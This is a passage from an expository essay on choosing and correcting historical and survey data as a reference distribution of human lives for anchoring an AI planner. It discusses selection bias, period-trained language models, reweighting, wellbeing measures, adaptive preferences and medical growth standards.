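An invented example shows how that could happen. Half the men in a country are 175 cm tall and half are 165 cm, and this never changes. When jobs are scarce, both groups enlist at the same rate, and the average recruit is 170 cm tall. Then the economy grows, employers pay well for strong workers, and tall men enlist at a third of the rate of short ones. Three in four recruits are now short, so the average height in the army's records falls by 2.5 cm to 167.5 cm, even though childhood conditions haven't worsened.

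They also devised a test for selection. Among fully grown men born in the same year, height shouldn't depend on the year they enlisted, because their childhoods were already over. If it does, the army was drawing on different kinds of men at different times. They found strong signs of selection in all four of the height samples they tried, but the test can't correct for it.

Ariell Zimran attempted the correction in 2019, using census records to model who enlisted. After adjustment, he still found a net fall in height of 0.64 inches between men born in 1832 and men born in 1860, though the path over time differed from the one in the raw records. So the decline may well have been real. Designers who took the enlistment records at face value would have got its direction right, but partly by luck.

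### Models that have read only old books

No one has assembled a base distribution of lives from a past era, but several groups have built distributions of past text by training language models only on writing from before a given year. Such a model assigns a probability to any piece of writing, and gives high probability to what people of that time might have written. The groups mostly want these models for studying history or AI itself.

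Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published between 1700 and 1913. To test whether the model's information stopped at 1913, they gave it short descriptions of historical events and measured the probability it assigned to each description. It assigned lower probabilities to events after the cutoff than to earlier ones, while a modern model assigned similarly high probabilities to events from all periods. Some information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 still got into the 1913 model, and they traced it to a later volume of a series that began before 1913.

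The corpus therefore covers a fairly well-defined period but not a well-defined population. Books from Harvard Library's collections make up 97.68% of the text. Only 0.07% comes from the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, where servants, pickpockets and market women answered questions in something like their own words. Luo and colleagues describe the corpus as centred on the United States and Britain, with no sources in other languages and no records from the rest of the English-speaking world. They did not systematically study how the mix of sources affects the model.

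In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, talkie, trained on more kinds of text. They used 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including newspapers, periodicals, patents and case law as well as books. They stopped at the end of 1930 because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States. They kept mainly to English because they are native speakers and wanted to check the sources themselves. Adding other languages is a high priority for them, partly to widen the range of perspectives.

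The developers of talkie trained it further to answer questions, using examples drawn from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Etiquette manuals describe how their authors thought people ought to behave, so a model trained on them may give a tidier impression of life in 1910 than most people living then would have recognised.

Kocur traced the sources of his Polish text in more detail than was done for the English models. One library in Kraków supplied 78.6% of it, so whatever that library did not collect or scan is scarce in the corpus too. Nearly all the documents come from the Internet Archive, and 94.2% of those are issues of periodicals. About 62% were published in Austria-Hungary and 23% in the Russian Empire, although more Poles lived under Russian rule.

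Even cleaning the text removed evidence about some people's lives more than others'. Kocur's software dropped lines with too few alphabetic words, since these are usually scanning errors. The dropped lines held 52% of all the digits in the text, so the cleaned version has less of the printed price lists and tables, which might have included the price of bread.

The models also reproduce the period's prejudices. One of them, prompted with a phrase about the Jewish question in Galicia, produced the stereotype of the wicked Jewish tavern-keeper. Many Galician Jews wrote in Yiddish, Hebrew or German, which a Polish corpus excludes by design. A record can thus contain nothing that a group of people wrote but still include characters their neighbours invented to portray them. For a reference distribution, this is worse than leaving the group out entirely, because the group appears to be represented.

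A missing source can even change where a period appears to end. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model on 12,262 Classical Chinese books selected as written before 1840. Court chronicles dominate the material from the Qing, the last imperial dynasty, and officials compiled each reign's chronicle only after the reign had ended. The chronicle for 1821 to 1850 dates from 1856, so it falls outside the corpus. The model's knowledge of events therefore starts to weaken in the 1820s, about twenty years before the cutoff. When Liu added the later court records to a smaller version of the model, much of this weakening disappeared.

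In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test of how well language models represent English writing from 1831 to 1930, and tried to include people who would otherwise be missing. They started with a random selection from Harvard's books and rejected well-known authors. Then they added works by women, the life story of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books published in cities such as Bombay, Madras and Peking. They do not call the resulting 187 texts a probability sample, and they accept that published writing disproportionately reflects elite experience, however hard one searches. They write that testing a model said to represent people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would require a different benchmark, which would be very difficult to construct.

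### What reweighting can repair

To correct a lopsided sample, survey researchers typically give each record a weight equal to its group's share of the population divided by its group's share of the records.

Suppose 10% of a population is prosperous but supplies 900 of 1,000 records, and everyone else supplies the other 100. Each prosperous record gets a weight of 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11, and each of the others gets 0.90/0.10, or 9. Prosperous lives then make up a tenth of the total weight, which matches their share of the population.

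The cost is precision, which the statistician Leslie Kish's formula for effective sample size measures:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is the weight of each record. The weights add up to 900 × 0.11 + 100 × 9 ≈ 1,000, and their squares add up to about 8,111, nearly all of it from the 100 scarce records. So n_eff is 1,000,000/8,111, or about 123. If ratings vary equally within both groups, the thousand records give an estimate of the population's average about as precise as 123 records drawn at random from the population would.

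Collecting more records of prosperous people hardly helps. With a million of them instead of 900, the effective sample size would still be only about 123, because the uncertainty comes from the scarce records of ordinary people. A hundred more of those would double it to 246. A budget is therefore best spent finding more records of ordinary people, and this is getting cheaper. *A Practitioner's Guide to Using Large Language Models and Generative AI* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how language models make handwritten ledgers and sound recordings usable for historians without strong programming skills. However, Levine and colleagues found that modern transcription systems sometimes insert modern facts into old documents.

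Correcting the proportions matters for safety as well as fairness. The quantilizer's guarantee limits expected hidden cost to 1/q times the average in the reference. If the records over-represent prosperous people by a factor of 9, and the false goods are all prosperous lives, the average hidden cost in the records is 9 times the population's. With q = 0.1, the limit rises from 10 to 90 times the population's average. Designers might therefore underestimate the limit ninefold if they judged a collection by the average hidden cost across all the lives people have really lived. In the earlier invented example, 0.2% of lives were false goods. Over-representation would raise their share of the records to 1.8%, and the worst-case chance of drawing one from 2% to 18%.

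Reweighting removes that factor of 9 but raises the weight of each of the few ordinary lives in the sample from 0.1% to 0.9% of the total. If a clerk or a sentimental grandson made one of those lives sound far happier than it was, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could choose that life up to 9% of the time. With q below 0.009, it could choose only that life. Designers can limit this risk by capping the weights, as survey researchers often do, but a cap brings back some of the original skew.

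The same trade-off arises in training language models. Making courtroom speech a tenth of the 1913 model's training text would have meant showing it each Old Bailey passage about 150 times as often as an average passage from the other sources. Models tend to memorise text repeated that often, so this one would have memorised a few thousand trials without learning much more about London's poor. Liu reweighted the Chinese corpus more gently, repeating the oldest texts up to 2.5 times and halving the share of religious canons. For Polish, scholars had already made a balanced corpus of fiction, essays, science, the press and drama, but it has only about a million words. Kocur calculates that this is enough to train a model of only about a hundred thousand parameters, thousands of times smaller than the smallest useful ones.

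The more serious limitation is that reweighting assumes the recorded members of a group resemble the unrecorded ones. Suppose a quarter of ordinary people could write, and the 100 in the sample are there because they could. On a scale from 0 to 10, the prosperous average 8, the ordinary people who could write average 5, and those who couldn't average 3. The true average is 3.95. The raw records give 7.7, and reweighting lowers this to 5.3, which removes about two-thirds of the error.

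The error that remains after reweighting is hard to notice. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 2, the usual 95% interval around the reweighted average runs from about 4.9 to 5.7, which excludes the true average by a wide margin. The effective sample size reflects only random error, so it would be just as large if all hundred writers had been lay preachers. Weighting by literacy as well would solve the problem if the sample included some people who couldn't write, but in this example it includes none.

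### People with no records at all

When a group leaves no records, the weight formula divides by zero, and reweighting the other records cannot restore the group. Both a quantilizer and a KL penalty then rule out any life with zero weight in the reference distribution, whether nobody ever lived that way or the people who did left no records.

Designers can at least state how much they don't know. If a fifth of the population left no records, and the rest average 5 on the 10-point scale, the overall average is between 4 and 6. Narrowing that range requires outside evidence about the missing people.

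Skeletons are the source least limited by social status, since everyone has one. Bones can reveal diet, injury, some diseases and approximate age at death. Excavations at the African Burial Ground in New York uncovered the remains of more than 400 people, most of them enslaved, whose bones show the strain of heavy labour. But infants' bones decay quickly, and the people in a cemetery who died at a given age were on average sicker than those who lived on. *The Osteological Paradox* (James Wood and colleagues, 1992) points out that a disease marks the skeleton only if the patient survives for a while, so a healthy-looking skeleton may belong to someone who died too fast for the damage to show. Skeletons can correct the weights on early death and hard labour, but they can't fill in other parts of a life, such as whether a person had friends.

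Court records preserve the speech of people who never wrote. Between 1318 and 1325, a bishop hunting heretics in the Pyrenees questioned shepherds and village women in such detail that the historian Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie could reconstruct life in their village, Montaillou, from the register. But the witnesses were frightened, and a scribe translated their testimony into Latin. People also come to court when something has gone wrong, so a collection relying on trials would contain far too much theft and violence. Designers can use court records for details mentioned in passing, such as what a witness was eating when she heard a scream, because the quarrel that brought her to court has less influence on those details.

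Oral history can reach people missing from court and tax records, if someone interviews them in time. In the late 1930s, a US government programme interviewed more than 2,300 people who had been enslaved. Slavery had ended over seventy years earlier, so everyone interviewed had lived past 70, and most had known slavery only as children. Many of the interviewers were white Southerners, and elderly Black people living on relief had good reason not to speak freely to them. Even with perfect interviewers, oral history goes back only one lifetime, so it could help a lot with a reference distribution covering the last century but couldn't help with one centred on 1121.

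The remaining option is to invent the missing responses. The psychologist Michael Varnum and colleagues have proposed asking language models trained on historical text to answer as members of past societies. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes their hope that such "faux individuals" can reflect the psychology of those societies. Varnum told Scientific American about a study that used ChatGPT to simulate participants in 70 large survey experiments, with results that correlated at about 0.9 with the actual ones. Those researchers could compare their simulation with living people, but testing a simulation of medieval farmers would require the records that are missing.

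Simulations of the past are improving, but where researchers can check them, they are still recognisable as simulations. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that modern models' imitations of period prose remained unconvincing even when the models were shown examples or trained further on it. In Chronologic, newer models had to write passages that might have appeared in a given time and place. The best scored 71.7, on a scale set so that genuine period answers average 90. Underwood and colleagues found that the models exaggerate whatever differs from present-day norms, so characters say "thee" where no one would have and women become implausibly pious. A reference distribution filled with such lives would reflect our stereotypes about the past.

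Models trained only on old text avoid some of this, and talkie did best of the open models at assigning probabilities to real period answers. An anchor needs this ability because the KL formula uses the reference's probability for each outcome. But Underwood and colleagues judged that no model yet does it well enough to support research on how manners changed, a much easier job than anchoring an AI. The models also get worse as the text gets scarcer. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* recounts how the historian Benjamin Breen found that prompts could push talkie towards Victorian or eighteenth-century verse but hardly any further back.

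A simulated life contains no evidence beyond what went into the simulator, and better models won't change that. If a language model reads 100 labourers' memoirs and writes 9,000 more, the collection looks large and balanced, but all its information about labourers still comes from those 100 memoirs and the model's training data. The new entries may also be less varied than real people, since models tend to smooth out differences between the documents they learn from. The main reason to trust the reference was that people had lived these lives. If a language model made up a false good, the collection would give it as much weight as a real life, even though nobody had experienced it.

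Simulation is easier to defend as a way to explore what we don't know. Designers could invent several quite different sets of lives for the unrecorded fifth of the population, some grim and some contented, each consistent with the bones and court records. They would then run the planner with each set. The missing records don't matter much for a decision if the planner makes the same choice every time. If its choice changes, the AI would be acting on a guess about people who left no records of their own, and the designers should stop it from going ahead or look for more records.

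## Judging which recorded lives went well

Even a complete record of a life can leave open whether it went well. Suppose the collection includes a laundress who lived from 1871 to 1934. She shared two rooms with her husband and five children, lost two other children, and coughed for her last twenty years. In a letter to her sister, she wrote that she had nothing to complain of. A curator, who decides which lives to remove, must judge whether her life went well before keeping or deleting her record. A quantilizer needs that judgment too, because it can't rank lives that have no scores.

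We could judge her life by her own report, which is favourable, or by objective conditions such as health, income and freedom, which were poor. An observer could also read the whole record and rate her life, like the people whose ratings are used to train a wellbeing classifier.

Only the laundress knew how her life felt, but most people in the past left no such report. Living conditions are easier to recover and to compare across centuries, but somebody has to choose which conditions matter and how much. The economist Amartya Sen (1985) also points out in *The Standard of Living* that a person can be well off without being well. An observer can weigh everything in the record, but tends to compare the recorded life with a familiar one. A rater in 2026 might give the laundress 3 out of 10, while her neighbours, who knew families of nine living in one room, might have given her 7.

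Observers can also be wrong about people alive today. In *The disability paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger found that about 54% of the people they interviewed who had serious, lasting disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, a higher share than most outsiders would have expected. A wellbeing classifier trained on outsiders' ratings would reproduce their error.

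### The Global Flourishing Study

Researchers can ask living people how their lives are going. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents the first wave of a survey of 202,898 people in 22 countries, counting Hong Kong. Gallup collected the answers, mainly in 2023, from samples designed to represent each country. The researchers plan to survey the same people every year for five years.

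The main score is the average of twelve answers, each from 0 to 10, with two questions in each of six areas:

- **Happiness:** how satisfied people are with life, and how happy they usually feel.
- **Health:** how they rate their physical and their mental health.
- **Meaning:** whether what they do is worthwhile, and whether they understand their purpose in life.
- **Character:** whether they always act to promote good, and whether they can give up some happiness now for more later.
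- **Relationships:** whether they are content with their friendships and relationships, and whether these are as satisfying as they would like.
- **Financial stability:** how often they worry about monthly expenses, and about safety, food or housing.

All twelve are self-reports, even the questions on health and money.

VanderWeele and colleagues calculate each country's average with and without the two financial questions, and take no position on whether money is part of wellbeing or only a cause of it. The table gives both averages for eight of the countries, with each country's rank among the 22 in brackets. The last two columns are illustrative calculations from those averages, showing roughly the average for the financial questions alone and the overall score if those questions carried half the total weight instead of a sixth.

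| Country | Without financial questions | With financial questions | Financial questions alone | Financial questions at half weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia | 8.47 (1st) | 8.10 (1st) | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Mexico | 8.19 (2nd) | 7.64 (4th) | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Israel | 8.00 (4th) | 7.87 (2nd) | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Brazil | 7.63 (9th) | 7.02 (15th) | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Tanzania | 7.48 (11th) | 7.19 (9th) | 5.7 | 6.6 |
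| United States | 7.18 (15th) | 7.11 (12th) | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Sweden | 7.04 (18th) | 7.10 (13th) | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Japan | 5.93 (22nd) | 5.89 (22nd) | 5.7 | 5.8 |

If a curator kept only the top eleven countries, adding money to the score would replace Brazil with Hong Kong. Giving money half weight would raise Sweden from 18th to 4th.

Sen describes a way to see which comparisons depend on the weights. If one life has more of something valuable than another, and no less of anything else valuable, it is better whatever the weights. Indonesia scores higher than Brazil both on money and on everything else taken together, so no weighting of the two can reverse their order. Mexico and Sweden each score higher on one of the two, so the rule doesn't rank them. A quantilizer needs every life ranked, so its designers would have to choose weights, and they should say which results depend on that choice.

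The choice of question also matters. The World Happiness Report, in which Sweden regularly ranks near the top, uses Cantril's ladder, which asks people to rate their life from the worst possible to the best possible. Madeline Holcombe reported for CNN in *How to flourish* that many of the countries that scored highest on flourishing did not do so well in happiness assessments. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* found that a single question about life satisfaction tracks the longer flourishing measure more closely than the ladder does. VanderWeele and colleagues found that people in richer countries tend to report more financial security but less meaning, though the researchers don't claim that growth destroys meaning.

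News reports called the results a ranking, which VanderWeele and colleagues had warned against because translations differ and people in different cultures may use a 0–10 scale differently. The researchers doubt that these differences fully explain Japan's low scores, since the same pattern appears in yes-or-no measures. But Tanzania did especially well on self-rated mental health and especially badly on depression compared with the other countries, which is hard to reconcile.

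The sample also doesn't represent the whole world. It includes no low-income countries, and its 22 countries average 5.91 on a Gallup measure of life evaluation, compared with 5.60 for 142 countries.

Even a perfect ranking of countries would be a poor guide to individual lives. If scores within each country follow a bell curve, the published averages and spreads imply that a random person in Japan would outscore a random person in Indonesia about one time in six. A curator who removed Japanese lives because of the country's low average would lose many people who were doing well.

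### Happiness estimated from old books

Consistent national surveys of life satisfaction go back only to the 1970s. In 2019, the psychologist Thomas Hills and three colleagues tried to estimate national happiness from 1820 onwards. They took lists of words that volunteers had rated by how good or bad each word made them feel, and used counts of those words in Google Books, a collection of more than eight million digitized volumes, to calculate the average rating of the words published each year in Britain, the United States, Germany and Italy.

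To check the index, they compared it with European survey answers from 1973 to 2009. After they removed each country's average, the correlation was 0.53, higher than life satisfaction's correlation with national income (0.36) or life expectancy (0.15). The index also fell during the American Civil War, the revolutions of 1848 and both world wars. From its relationship with other long-run data, they calculated that a year of internal conflict lowered the index by as much as a 30% fall in income per person would. The index had no clear long-run trend, although incomes rose enormously.

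The correlation is respectable, but it leaves about 72% of the variation unexplained. Because the check removes each country's average, it supports comparisons between years within a country, not between countries. It also covers only three rich democracies over 37 years, so applying the index to 1820 means using it outside the conditions in which it was tested.

Hills and colleagues recognised several of these problems. Nazi censors kept bad news out of German books, so the index probably overstates German happiness in the 1940s. Over the nineteenth century, books reached a wider public, and realist novelists began to describe poverty that earlier writers had ignored, which could lower the index even if lives were improving. They tried to correct for such changes with statistical controls, and found similar patterns in newspapers and magazines. In TheScienceBreaker's *Our unfolding happiness*,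 they accept that comparisons across time involve many unlikely assumptions, partly because the kinds of people who wrote changed.

Eitan Pechenick, Christopher Danforth and Peter Dodds had already argued in 2015 that Google Books resembles a library with one copy of each book, so an obscure volume counts as much as a bestseller, and that scientific writing takes up a growing share of the collection through the twentieth century. In 2021, Johan Bollen and colleagues used Google Books to report a recent surge in phrases associated with depressed thinking. Benjamin Schmidt, Steven Piantadosi and Kyle Mahowald replied that the mix of books had changed, which could explain the apparent surge.

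For a reference distribution, the index might help mark bad years, such as those of a civil war. It can't show whether the laundress's life went well, because it gives one number for everyone in Britain in 1900, based on the words of people who published books.

### Contentment in bad conditions

Income per person is about 60 times higher in the United States than in Tanzania, according to figures in *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*. Yet Tanzania's average flourishing score is slightly higher, with or without the financial questions. Perhaps Tanzanians have more of what matters, or use the scale differently. They may also have formed what philosophers call adaptive preferences, where people who can't get much learn to be satisfied with little.

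The standard argument against relying on such satisfaction has four premises:

1. People's wants adjust to what they can get. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, takes his title from the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox doesn't choose this attitude. It forms without his noticing.
2. The adjustment leaves the deprivation in place. Sen imagines someone poor, exploited, overworked and ill, whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content with his lot.
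3. How well people live depends on what their lives are like, as well as how they feel about them. Sen accepts that happiness is valuable, but denies that it is the only thing that counts.
4. A measure of satisfaction can't tell resignation from the fulfilment of wants that a person formed freely. Elster makes this point about an imaginary device for measuring pleasure, and it applies equally to a survey.

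So a report of satisfaction can't establish by itself that a life went well, though this doesn't mean the life went badly. The laundress may have been resigned, or she may have loved her family and enjoyed her work.

The premise most open to doubt is that how well someone lives depends on more than how they feel. Anyone who thinks wellbeing is the same as happiness will reject it and say that Sen's contented labourer is doing well, however unjustly others treat him. Sen's example is persuasive against this view, but it relies on intuition.

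The evidence suggests that people adapt, but not fully. In the Global Flourishing Study, unemployed people average 6.51 and employees 7.20, so unemployment still hurts. The gap is 1.50 points in the United States but only 0.09 in Kenya. People in Kenya may have adapted to unemployment, or having a job may make less difference there, and the survey doesn't show which.

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Martha Nussbaum (2001) applies the argument to women, many of whom have not wanted things that she considers central to a good human life. She describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who seemed to feel no anger that their village had no reliable clean water. After a government programme encouraged them to question their situation, they became much more discontented and started asking officials for water, electricity and a health visitor. A curator who judged lives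 by satisfaction would have to count the programme as a harm, at least until the village got clean water.

Elster gives a historical version, which is easier to follow with invented numbers. Before the Industrial Revolution, people want little and have a total satisfaction of 100. Industry makes them richer, but their wants grow faster than their incomes, and satisfaction falls to 80. With their new wants, they would get only 50 from going back and 120 from a still richer society, so they don't want to return. Adding up satisfaction favours the pre-industrial society. Elster thinks this is wrong, because a large gain in people's ability to form their own wants can outweigh a small loss of satisfaction. A curator who used satisfaction alone would keep the pre-industrial lives and delete those of people who had begun to want more.

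### When the outsider is wrong

An obvious objection is that this lets outsiders overrule people about their own lives. *Amartya Sen as paternalist* (2011), a post from the IEA, a free-market think tank, calls Sen's use of adaptive preferences dangerous for this reason. Some philosophers count only the desires people would have if well informed, but *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that stricter tests of this kind can encourage policies that override what people actually want. It adds that highly idealized preferences could not guide policy in practice.

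Nussbaum raises the same worry about her own approach. She answers that governments should make sure people can do certain things, such as eat well or take part in politics, and then leave them to choose. Someone who fasts for religious reasons has the option of eating, while someone who is starving does not. But Nussbaum admits that her idea of choice involves a kind of critical reasoning that many people don't use.

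Her answer is also hard to apply to the dead, because records describe what the laundress did far more often than what she could have done. Nobody can now interfere with her life, but removing it from the reference distribution could affect people in the future. If a curator removes every contented life lived in poverty, an AI anchored to the rest will steer people away from such lives, including people who would choose a small farm or a monastery.

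Such lives can contain much good. Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener interviewed 83 people in Calcutta in 2001, including slum dwellers, sex workers and people who slept on the streets. On average, these people were slightly dissatisfied with life as a whole but satisfied with particular parts of it. An outsider who saw only the poverty would have missed that satisfaction. But they hadn't adapted so thoroughly that they called everything fine. The women in Andhra Pradesh may also have adapted less than it seemed, since a person can prefer clean water all along without being angry about lacking it.

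Elster offers some ways to recognise wants that people haven't just adapted to their options. If a person knew they were free to do otherwise, necessity didn't create the want. A monk who could have left is better evidence for monastic life than one whose parents gave him to the monastery at seven. Wanting things that are out of reach is also a good sign, because it means the person hasn't limited their wants to what is available. A person's wants are suspect when losing one option reverses their ranking of the others, as if the fox, who had always preferred raspberries to strawberries, gave up on grapes and then preferred strawberries. Elster concedes that he has no general test for freely formed wants.

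These signs suggest treating complaints and contentment differently. When people complain of hunger or a cruel master, a curator can usually believe them, because adaptation would have made them complain less. When they report contentment in terrible conditions, the curator should look for evidence that they had alternatives and, if there is none, score the life as a range. The laundress's range might be 3 to 7, which is too wide to justify either excluding her life or using it as a model.

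### A household of five

Judging lives one at a time misses injustice, which is a relation between lives. In an invented example, a household has a landowner and four bonded labourers working off debts that never shrink. Each labourer grows 10 sacks of grain a year and hands over 6 to the landowner, who grows nothing and lives on the 24 sacks he collects. Raters who see each record separately give him 9 out of 10, for a life of leisure, friends and music, and give each labourer 2. The household's average is 3.4.

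A curator who removes every life that scores below 5 removes the labourers, and the average rises to 9. But the landowner's diary still describes meals made from grain that other people grew. An AI that gives 100 people his life needs 2,400 sacks of grain a year. Machines might produce the grain, which would be a fine outcome. Without machines, growing it under the arrangement in the diary would take 400 bonded labourers.

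Whether the anchor prevents this depends on whom it covers. If it applies to everyone in the future that the AI brings about, it rules out the labourers' lives, which now have zero weight. If it applies only to the 100 people whose lives the AI is choosing, the future can still include the labourers as part of those people's circumstances, and the average score will still be 9.

Deleting the labourers also removes the evidence of what they lost to make the landowner comfortable. Suppose all five had worked and kept what they grew. Each would have had 10 sacks, and the raters might have given each life 6. Compared with that arrangement, the landowner gains 3 points and the four labourers lose 16 between them. Weighing his gain against their loss takes more than arithmetic. The philosopher John Broome, reviewing Sen's *On Ethics and Economics* in the London Review of Books, held that comparing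 the good of different people is itself a value judgement.

Scoring the household as a whole would avoid counting the landowner's 9 by itself, but it would also lower the score for the good things in his life that harmed nobody. A curator could instead ask which of those things he would have kept if the labourers had been free to leave. He would probably have kept his friendships and music, but not a life without work. Curators can seldom answer such questions from the records, and people outside an estate usually depended on its labour too. If slavery was anywhere near as common as Fabiano and Clare estimate, a great many comfortable lives in the record depended on forced labour.

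### Learning that subordination makes women content

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from accurate verdicts. In an invented set of 1,000 women's lives, 900 lived under a husband's legal authority and 100 were independent. Few well-paid jobs were open to women, so most of the independent women were poor. The table shows how many in each group were content.

| | Under a husband's authority | Independent |
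| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure income | 490 of 700 (70%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Insecure income | 50 of 200 (25%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| All | 540 of 900 (60%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

At each level of income, the independent women were more often content than the subordinate women. But a model trained without income data is fitted only to the bottom row, so it will predict that women are much more likely to be content under a husband's authority. If a planner then uses the conditional sampling described earlier to draw only content lives, 94% of the women in its sample will be subordinate, up from 90% in the full set.

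Recording incomes helps, but only ten women in the set had both a secure income and independence. Eight of them were content, so the true rate for such women could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%, and we can't use the model to tell whether they do better or worse than secure women under a husband's authority. The labels may also be biased. If some of the subordinate women had learned to be satisfied with what the law allowed them, the 70% overstates how well their lives went.

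Real surveys contain associations that could mislead a model in the same way. In most countries in the Global Flourishing Study, married people report higher flourishing than single people, but they score 0.39 points lower in India and 0.35 points lower in Tanzania. A model trained only on the other countries might treat marriage as good for people everywhere. VanderWeele and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show causation.

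Collecting more records from the same period would add only one secure, independent woman per hundred lives. Such women are scarce in the invented record because law and custom in the society it describes kept most women from having both money and independence. To learn how women live without those barriers, a model would need evidence from societies that had removed them.

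## What medicine learned from choosing reference populations

Doctors also need a reference population to decide what a healthy body is like. To tell whether a girl is growing well, a paediatrician compares her with other children, and the comparison misleads if hunger or illness has held most of them back. Doctors can use a descriptive reference, which describes a population as it is, whatever its troubles, or a prescriptive standard, which describes a population chosen for its good conditions. They use the standard to say how people should be. Both kinds have been used long enough for researchers to count what changed when one replaced another.

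### The weights missing from the American charts

A boy at the 95th percentile for weight on a growth chart is heavier than 95% of the boys his age in the reference population, so the choice of that population determines what counts as heavy.

*2000 CDC Growth Charts for the United States* (Kuczmarski, Ogden and Guo, 2002) reports that the most widely used American growth charts from 1946 to 1976 were based on white children living near Iowa City or in Boston. The infant data in the 1977 replacements came from a single study of mainly formula-fed, white, middle-class babies in southwestern Ohio, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended a version of those charts for use worldwide. Breastfed babies usually gain weight more slowly than formula-fed babies after the first few months. Many healthy breastfed babies therefore seemed to be falling behind, which gave their mothers a bad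 reason to switch to formula.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued new growth charts in 2000, based mainly on five national surveys conducted between 1963 and 1994. The agency left out the weights of children aged six and over from the last survey because they were heavier than children in the earlier ones. A CDC training page explains that including those weights would have raised the 95th percentile, so fewer children would have counted as having obesity. The agency kept the same children's heights, so a ten-year-old examined in 1990 helped to define normal height but not normal weight.

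CDC counts a child as having obesity if the child's body mass index (weight divided by height squared) is at or above the 95th percentile of a reference population. By that measure, 19.7% of Americans aged 2 to 19 had obesity between 2017 and 2020, compared with 5% of the reference population. If CDC recalculated the 95th percentile from those children's measurements, their obesity rate would drop to 5% by definition, and about three-quarters of the children with obesity would lose the label with no change in their weight.

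The surveys alone could not justify leaving the weights out, because the figures were equally consistent with children in 1990 being too heavy and children in 1965 having been too thin. The case for the omission depended on separate evidence that excess weight leads to diabetes and heart disease. Designers of a reference distribution for flourishing would need similar outside evidence before removing a decade whose lives looked unlike those of earlier decades.

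Estimating percentiles near the edge of a distribution also requires data from many children. Kuczmarski and colleagues needed 400 to 500 children at each age, and they pooled surveys spanning three decades because no single survey had enough. A quantilizer also needs a large reference sample, since it draws only from the top of its reference distribution.

### Children raised in good conditions

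WHO took the prescriptive approach in 2006. Its standards for children under five come from 8,440 children in Pelotas (Brazil), Accra, Delhi, Muscat, Oslo and Davis (California). According to *Change in Growth Status and Obesity Rates among Saudi Children and Adolescents*, between 1997 and 2003 researchers followed one group from birth to 24 months and measured a second group once, at ages 18 to 71 months.

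Families had to be well enough off for their children to grow without hindrance. In the group followed from birth, mothers had to be non-smokers, feed their babies only or almost only breast milk for at least four months, and continue breastfeeding for at least a year. Each baby had to be a full-term single birth with no serious illness.

Few people met all these conditions. According to *Enrolment and Baseline Characteristics in the WHO Multicentre Growth Reference Study* (2006), researchers screened 13,741 mothers and babies for the group followed from birth. About 83% were ineligible and another 5% declined. Of the 1,743 pairs who enrolled, about half finished the study and kept to the rules on feeding and smoking. WHO used 882 of these children to build the standards, about 6% of those screened. In the older group, 31% of the 21,510 children screened remained. Low socio-economic status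 was the main reason for exclusion in Brazil, Ghana, India and Oman.

Doctors still apply the results to the kinds of children the researchers turned away. *Infant growth and body composition from birth to 24 months*, a later study with criteria consistent with WHO's, excluded mothers living with HIV and mothers without a secondary education. A standard is supposed to be applied to children outside the group it was based on. A doctor treating a short, poor child wants to know how tall she would probably have been with better food, and the heights of other poor children can't show that.

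Children at the six sites grew similarly under good conditions. Differences between the sites accounted for about 3% of the variation in length over the first two years, compared with about 70% for differences between children at the same site. This is the best evidence for using one standard everywhere.

WHO chose these children mainly by their circumstances rather than their size, so a short child of healthy, well-fed parents stayed in. This method keeps the ordinary variation between people, which choosing by results would remove. If WHO had kept only the tallest half of the sample and treated the bottom 2.3% of that half as too short, the cut-off would have been just above the median of the full sample, and slightly more than half of these healthy children would have fallen below it.

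WHO did not strictly follow this principle for weight. Many children in the older group were heavy despite their good conditions, so it dropped the measurements of those whose weight was more than two standard deviations above the median for their height.

Under the new standards, many more children qualified for therapeutic feeding, even though no child had become thinner. In 2009, WHO and UNICEF stated that the new standards put two to four times as many children aged six months to five years below the line for severe wasting, a dangerously low weight for height, as the old reference did.

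However, good conditions don't make all bodies alike. Valerie Natale and Anuradha Rajagopalan reviewed growth studies worldwide in 2014 and found that average head size in many populations differed so much from WHO's standard that doctors could suspect disorders in healthy children. WHO also tried the prescriptive approach on growth before birth. Its protocol, *WHO multicentre study for the development of growth standards from fetal life*, called for recruiting well-educated women of high socio-economic status in ten countries, so that the curves would reflect the growth potential of fetuses. The results, published in 2017, showed that fetal weight still differed between countries.

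The approach also gets harder as people grow up. For its 2007 charts of school-age children, WHO reused the American data behind the 1977 charts, because its experts thought nobody could control an older child's surroundings well enough to repeat the earlier study. A prescriptive reference for whole lives would require eighty years of good conditions and agreement about which conditions are good. Nearly everyone agrees that a baby needs milk and clean air, but people disagree about whether an adult needs marriage, religion or paid work.

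### Small lungs that counted as normal

People can be healthy without having had good conditions, and tests of lung function show what can go wrong when researchers choose a reference population by health alone. A spirometer measures how much air someone can blow out and how fast. Doctors compare the result with a prediction for healthy people of the same age, sex and height, and for decades many of them also adjusted the prediction for race.

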